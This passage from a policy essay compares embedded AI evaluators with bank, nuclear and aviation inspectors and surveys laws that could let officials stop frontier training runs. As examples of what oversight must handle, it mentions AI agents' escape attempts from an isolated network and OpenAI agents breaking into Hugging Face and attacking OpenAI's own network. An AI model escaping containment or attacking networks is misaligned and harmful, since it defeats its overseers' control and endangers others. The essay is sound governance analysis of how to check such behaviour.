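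GAO's argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that rotation prevents capture. The best related study is Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi's *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, usually every 12 or 18 months, so both grade the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The study shows that the choice of examiner affects the rating, but it does not isolate the effect of familiarity, because the two kinds of supervisor also differ in their resources and in how much they care about the local economy.

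Rotation also means losing knowledge, as happened at the New York Fed. In *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, an Arabic translation of his opinion article, Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes suggests a three-year limit for AI because the technology changes faster than banking. He thinks the comparison with banks is apt. At the invented company's pace of one generation every 120 days, an evaluator would still see nine generations in three years, long enough to grow comfortable.

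Written records can reduce the harm from both familiarity and rotation. GAO's 2019 review found that OCC examiners did not have to document the internal discussions behind important decisions and had to delete drafts of key documents, so a successor could not see whether someone had softened a finding. GAO based this on three examinations and interviews with 69 employees, a sample too small to show how often it happened. The OCC agreed with only one of GAO's nine recommendations. FDIC examiners at two banks told GAO they were concerned that managers changed conclusions without consulting them. Embedded evaluators could keep every draft so a later team could see what changed after the developer commented.

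### What made inspection bind

Inspectors in all three industries depend on legal powers that someone else holds. A nuclear plant cannot run without a licence and an aircraft cannot carry passengers without a certificate, so companies have a reason to satisfy the inspector before a dispute begins. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that without the threat of punishment, supervisors would become "mere well-informed spectators to a catastrophic failure".

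Legal power was not enough at Boeing, where the authorised employees who made the findings worked for the company they were checking. METR's staff have a separate employer, which makes it easier for them to object than it was for Boeing's employees. According to Clubic, Anthropic also keeps METR's embedded team apart from METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were not its employees and had legal power over it, but they moved too slowly. They had been preparing an enforcement action for months when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day. An inspector can stop fast-moving work, such as a training run, in time only if she can reach someone who can order a halt that day, or if the rules require the company to stop without an order.

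A rule of that kind needs a settled standard. The ban on leaks at Davis-Besse was clear, but the NRC still hesitated because the leak was hidden. If the rule is also vague, the company can dispute both what happened and whether it matters.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI has no settled standard of safety. Nuclear engineers estimate how often an accident would damage a reactor's core, and banks estimate how much they could lose on a bad day. These measures have failed before, but inspectors and companies at least agree on what they are measuring. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* acknowledges AI's lack of such a measure and argues that it strengthens the case for supervisors who can use their own judgement. The lack of a standard is a good reason to give supervisors wide access, but it also makes a decision to stop training harder to defend, because the developer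 can always reply that another competent evaluator would have judged differently.

AI companies and outside evaluators told NPR that evaluation science is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as intended. California has asked a group of experts to recommend whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, Tom's Guide reports.

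Even without an agreed measure, evaluators can borrow some methods from banking. An evaluator can ask how a chief executive became comfortable with lifting a hold, and judge whether the answer is sound. Hughes also proposes adapting the annual stress tests in which large banks must show that they could survive a severe recession. The Federal Reserve keeps the scenarios secret beforehand so that banks cannot rehearse. An AI company would have to show that its staff could override or shut down a system in a scenario they had not seen. Such a drill might have revealed in advance that OpenAI's automatic stop would fail, as it did on 20 September.

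AI also has far fewer inspectors. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag, says the bank comparison "works against" Anthropic because banks have whole teams of resident examiners and processes that have been examined for decades. According to the essay on continuous supervision, three to six American companies are at the frontier. If each had a team the size of the Federal Reserve's in 2014, they would need 45 to 120 evaluators in total, and 120 is more than twice METR's entire staff. The shortage is easier to fix than the missing standard, since even 120 people would be a small expense for companies of this size.

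An AI model also changes while evaluators are inspecting it. A reactor's basic design stays the same for decades, so inspectors can learn what normal operation looks like. A model may behave differently after another week of training, and the next model may need new tests. Inspectors can make serious mistakes when a product changes, even in an industry with settled rules. Key FAA engineers relied on outdated information about one piece of software on the 737 MAX. To avoid the same mistake, an evaluator would need to know which checkpoint a finding concerns and what the developer has changed since.

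The most important difference is that METR has no regulator behind it. A bank examiner's agency can issue an order if the bank ignores her, whereas METR can publish its findings if Anthropic ignores it. In July, Amodei supported a stronger arrangement, a federal agency modelled on the FAA that could, from its first day, block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The existing federal centre for testing AI is far from having such powers. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a tiny division of the Commerce Department with an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear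 political influence over the centre's findings. An embedded evaluator could send the centre an urgent warning about a training run, but the centre would need more staff to check the warning and legal power to act on it.

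## Laws that could make a gate binding

The main American state laws on frontier AI require developers to disclose how they manage risks, but they give no official the power to stop a training run. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce stop one in an emergency. European officials can already take a model off the market, but only after it has been trained.

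| Instrument | What it covers | Who inspects | Who can order a stop | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Training and deployment | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | Nobody outside the company | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Release, plus reports on the risks of internal use | No outside inspector; developers report to the state | Nobody | Since January 2026 |
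| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Nobody | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers' safety disclosures | An independent auditor, once a year | None reported | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Mainly models on the European market | The European Commission and experts it appoints | The Commission, for models on the market | Enforceable since August 2026 |
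| FRONTIER Act | Plans for release and internal use; emergency orders also reach training | A yearly auditor, and licensed verifiers at the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent | Not law |

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page Accord on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

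At the invented company, an outside evaluator could report the three escape attempts to this committee without relying on the chief executive. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so the company could choose an evaluator whose method is lenient. If the committee read her report and let the run continue, she would have no official to turn to.

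The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. For now, Trump prefers what he calls corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He has set up a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

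### The laws already passed

SB 53 makes a developer's own gate binding in California, though only weakly. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, and if they break it, the state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose the invented company's framework requires training to stop when the escape rate exceeds 1%, and the chief executive lets the run continue at 3.5%. If a day's delay costs $20 million, as in the earlier example, the maximum fine for one violation equals the cost of a 72-minute delay.

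The company also decides what goes into the framework that the state enforces, so it can leave out a gate it dislikes. Anthropic, as thezvi noted, already keeps a separate framework for its real decisions.

New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely, but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident and raises the maximum fine for repeated violations to $3 million. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators later removed that ban.

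In Illinois, the yearly audit could establish that a company had ignored its gate, but at the invented company's pace, three generations of models would pass between audits. Two California proposals deal with who is fit to do such work. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 provided for state-approved private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 for a public register of AI auditors. Either could help with the conflicts of interest in embedded evaluation, but auditors would still need someone with the power to act on their findings.

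The European Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce demands for documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, as much as 75 days of delay would cost. But the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission controls something close to a release gate. A developer outside Europe could keep using a recalled model to build the next one.

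### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, just after the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

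The bill requires a developer to explain in its published framework how it decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, but not how it decides whether to continue training. A developer that makes a major change to its framework has 30 days to publish a justification. The invented company could raise its limit from 1% to 5% the day after a bad test result and finish the run before it had to explain why.

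Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. The auditor could accept a fee, but neither party could have a financial interest in the other. The largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions were good enough. These verifiers could see unredacted records at any time, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. METR has to negotiate for this kind of access.

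A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a good reason to report faults in writing, which may offset some of the pressure to please a paying client.

If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development as well as its deployment, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The evaluator still could not order a hold herself, but she could take her evidence to the Secretary.

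That official could act only in extreme cases. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of several listed ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, so a verifier watching OpenAI's agents in July would have had to argue that something far worse was impending. Her case would be even weaker if it rested on three escape attempts inside an isolated network.

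A model passes an ordinary assessment if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a model will probably bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model passes. A developer with optimistic forecasts of its model's benefits could use this test to justify a lot of danger.

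Even supporters want the government to be able to act sooner. Fathom (2026), which developed the idea of licensed verifiers, asked for tools to make companies close gaps in their precautions early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A separate bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). Such a duty would have been relevant to OpenAI's run of 20 September, which failed to stop automatically.

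Congress has passed none of these bills. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote of the full House in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 29 November the sponsors were rewriting the bill and had not released a full new text (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses and seem eager to investigate AI companies, but it is unclear what legislation they will pursue (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

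### What Amodei asked for in June and in November

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure laws were no longer enough. He wanted qualified third parties to test frontier models for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release if a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.

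Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days.

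The power that Amodei proposed in June would have been useless against the attack on Hugging Face a month later, because OpenAI had not released the model that led it. In November he extended the power to training and internal use. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language news report, sets out his five principles for a law that would bind only frontier companies:

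- Risk assessments. A company assesses alignment, monitoring and security whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release.
- Tests and audits. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or an internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access.
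- A speed limit on self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
- Pacing. An agency sets capability thresholds and can block the training or deployment of a model that passes one without a matching improvement in safety.

Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds. He suggests that a qualified agency set them, such as the small federal centre for testing AI.

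Anthropic's six-week delay and its 14-day wait are voluntary first steps towards these rules. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and built tightly restricted computing clusters to make its models' parameters harder to steal. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, adds that small-scale research continues during the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if security and safety are not good enough by January. Under the second principle, a regulator could decide whether they are good enough, instead of Anthropic.

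### The effect of a speed limit

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, as in the earlier example, Anthropic's 14-day wait sets research back about five days per generation, and a wait of 60 to 90 days sets it back 20 to 30 days.

The invented company builds a generation every 120 days and already loses some time to tests and holds. The statutory wait would lower its relative pace from 92% to between 75% and 80%. Over the six generations it would otherwise build in two years, the wait alone would add four to six months. If a new model made research ten times as fast, the company would lose 81 days per generation to a 90-day wait. The rule therefore slows a company most when AI does most of the research, which is the situation Amodei fears.

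A company could weaken the rule by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, so that none counted as "much more capable". It could also stretch the exemption for safety work, because some methods, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, improve both safety and usefulness. An embedded evaluator could look up who had used the new model during the wait and for what, while an inspector who visited once a year would have to reconstruct this from records.

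### Objections to a stop power

Amodei concedes in his June essay that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that people may not foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic supported disclosure laws in earlier years partly for these reasons. He now argues that the dangers have become definite, and that licensed private organisations could do the testing if the government lacks the staff. Their tests would help officials understand a model, but somebody in government would still have to decide whether its risks were acceptable.

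Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. This is not quite fair, because the June essay calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though it does not explain how that protection would work. Critics already fear political influence over the federal testing centre.

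Le Pogam also thinks rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

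Such exemptions protect a start-up only until it grows. The cost of audits and licensed verifiers might then be a greater burden for it than for Anthropic. Amodei's reply is more convincing for the speed limit, because a company that is catching up could keep using its existing models while the leader waited to use its new one.

The same feature makes the speed limit risky if the company catching up is Chinese. If the wait delayed American developers by four to six months over two years and Chinese developers did not slow down, a lead of six to 12 months would shrink by at least a third and could disappear. Amodei would combine the domestic rules with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of foreign data centres. If those measures slowed Chinese developers by a similar amount, the lead would remain, so the case for a long wait depends heavily on how well the measures work.

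### Federal law and the states

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting state laws stand if they are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That change would require someone to decide which state laws qualify.

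A state power to stop training is not among the three subjects, so even the original clause might leave it in place. The Great American AI Act, another proposal from the same two members, would probably override it. Saxena reports that their June draft would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build models, including what they do before deployment.

At a December debate on federal preemption of state AI laws, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, answered that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. The White House had called Fiefia's own frontier AI bill "unfixable" in February, and it died in Utah's senate, according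 to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

States can keep their own disclosure laws without much conflict, because a developer can send a different report to each state. States would have more trouble enforcing a stop order, since a developer could move the run to computers elsewhere. That is a good reason to give a federal authority the power to stop runs. Fiefia also calls for the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

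Diario TI reports that Amodei now agrees that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits. However, it also reports that a draft law from Anthropic that became public in October aimed to override state laws.

### What a stop order during training would need

To order a stop, officials need a trigger they can apply within hours. "Imminent catastrophic risk" requires a forecast that experts may dispute for weeks. A law could instead list events that officials can confirm from network and computing records, such as a model reaching a computer outside its isolated network, an automatic stop failing, or a company lifting its own hold without meeting the condition for resuming. Officials could then act without proving that disaster was near.

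An order to stop training also depends on timely notice. Under SB 53 a developer usually has 15 days to report a critical incident, and even the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours begin only when the verifier has reached a conclusion. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and began to attack OpenAI's own network two days later. A verifier who had concluded on 11 July that the agents were dangerous could lawfully have waited until 14 July to refer the matter. The order would need same-day notice from both the developer and the evaluator.

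Someone competent has to be available to receive that notice. The Secretary of Commerce runs a large department and would depend on technical staff, but the federal testing centre is tiny. A law could let a senior career official order a short stop and require the Secretary to confirm or cancel it. That would save time and make it harder for a company with friends in the administration to prevent a stop.

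A public authority would also act on much weaker evidence than a developer would. In the earlier example, a failure would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion, while a ten-day stop would cost $200 million. A developer that counted only its own losses would stop if the chance of failure were above 10%, while an authority that counted everyone's losses would stop if it were above about 0.4%.

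Near that lower limit, more than 99% of stops would turn out to be unnecessary, so developers need a fast appeal. Banks have ten days to ask a court to lift an emergency order. For a training run, the order itself could expire after ten days unless the authority persuaded a judge to extend it. The company could then resume from its last checkpoint, having lost little except time. The order should stay in force while the judge considers the appeal. Otherwise, a company could file one just to finish the run before the hearing.
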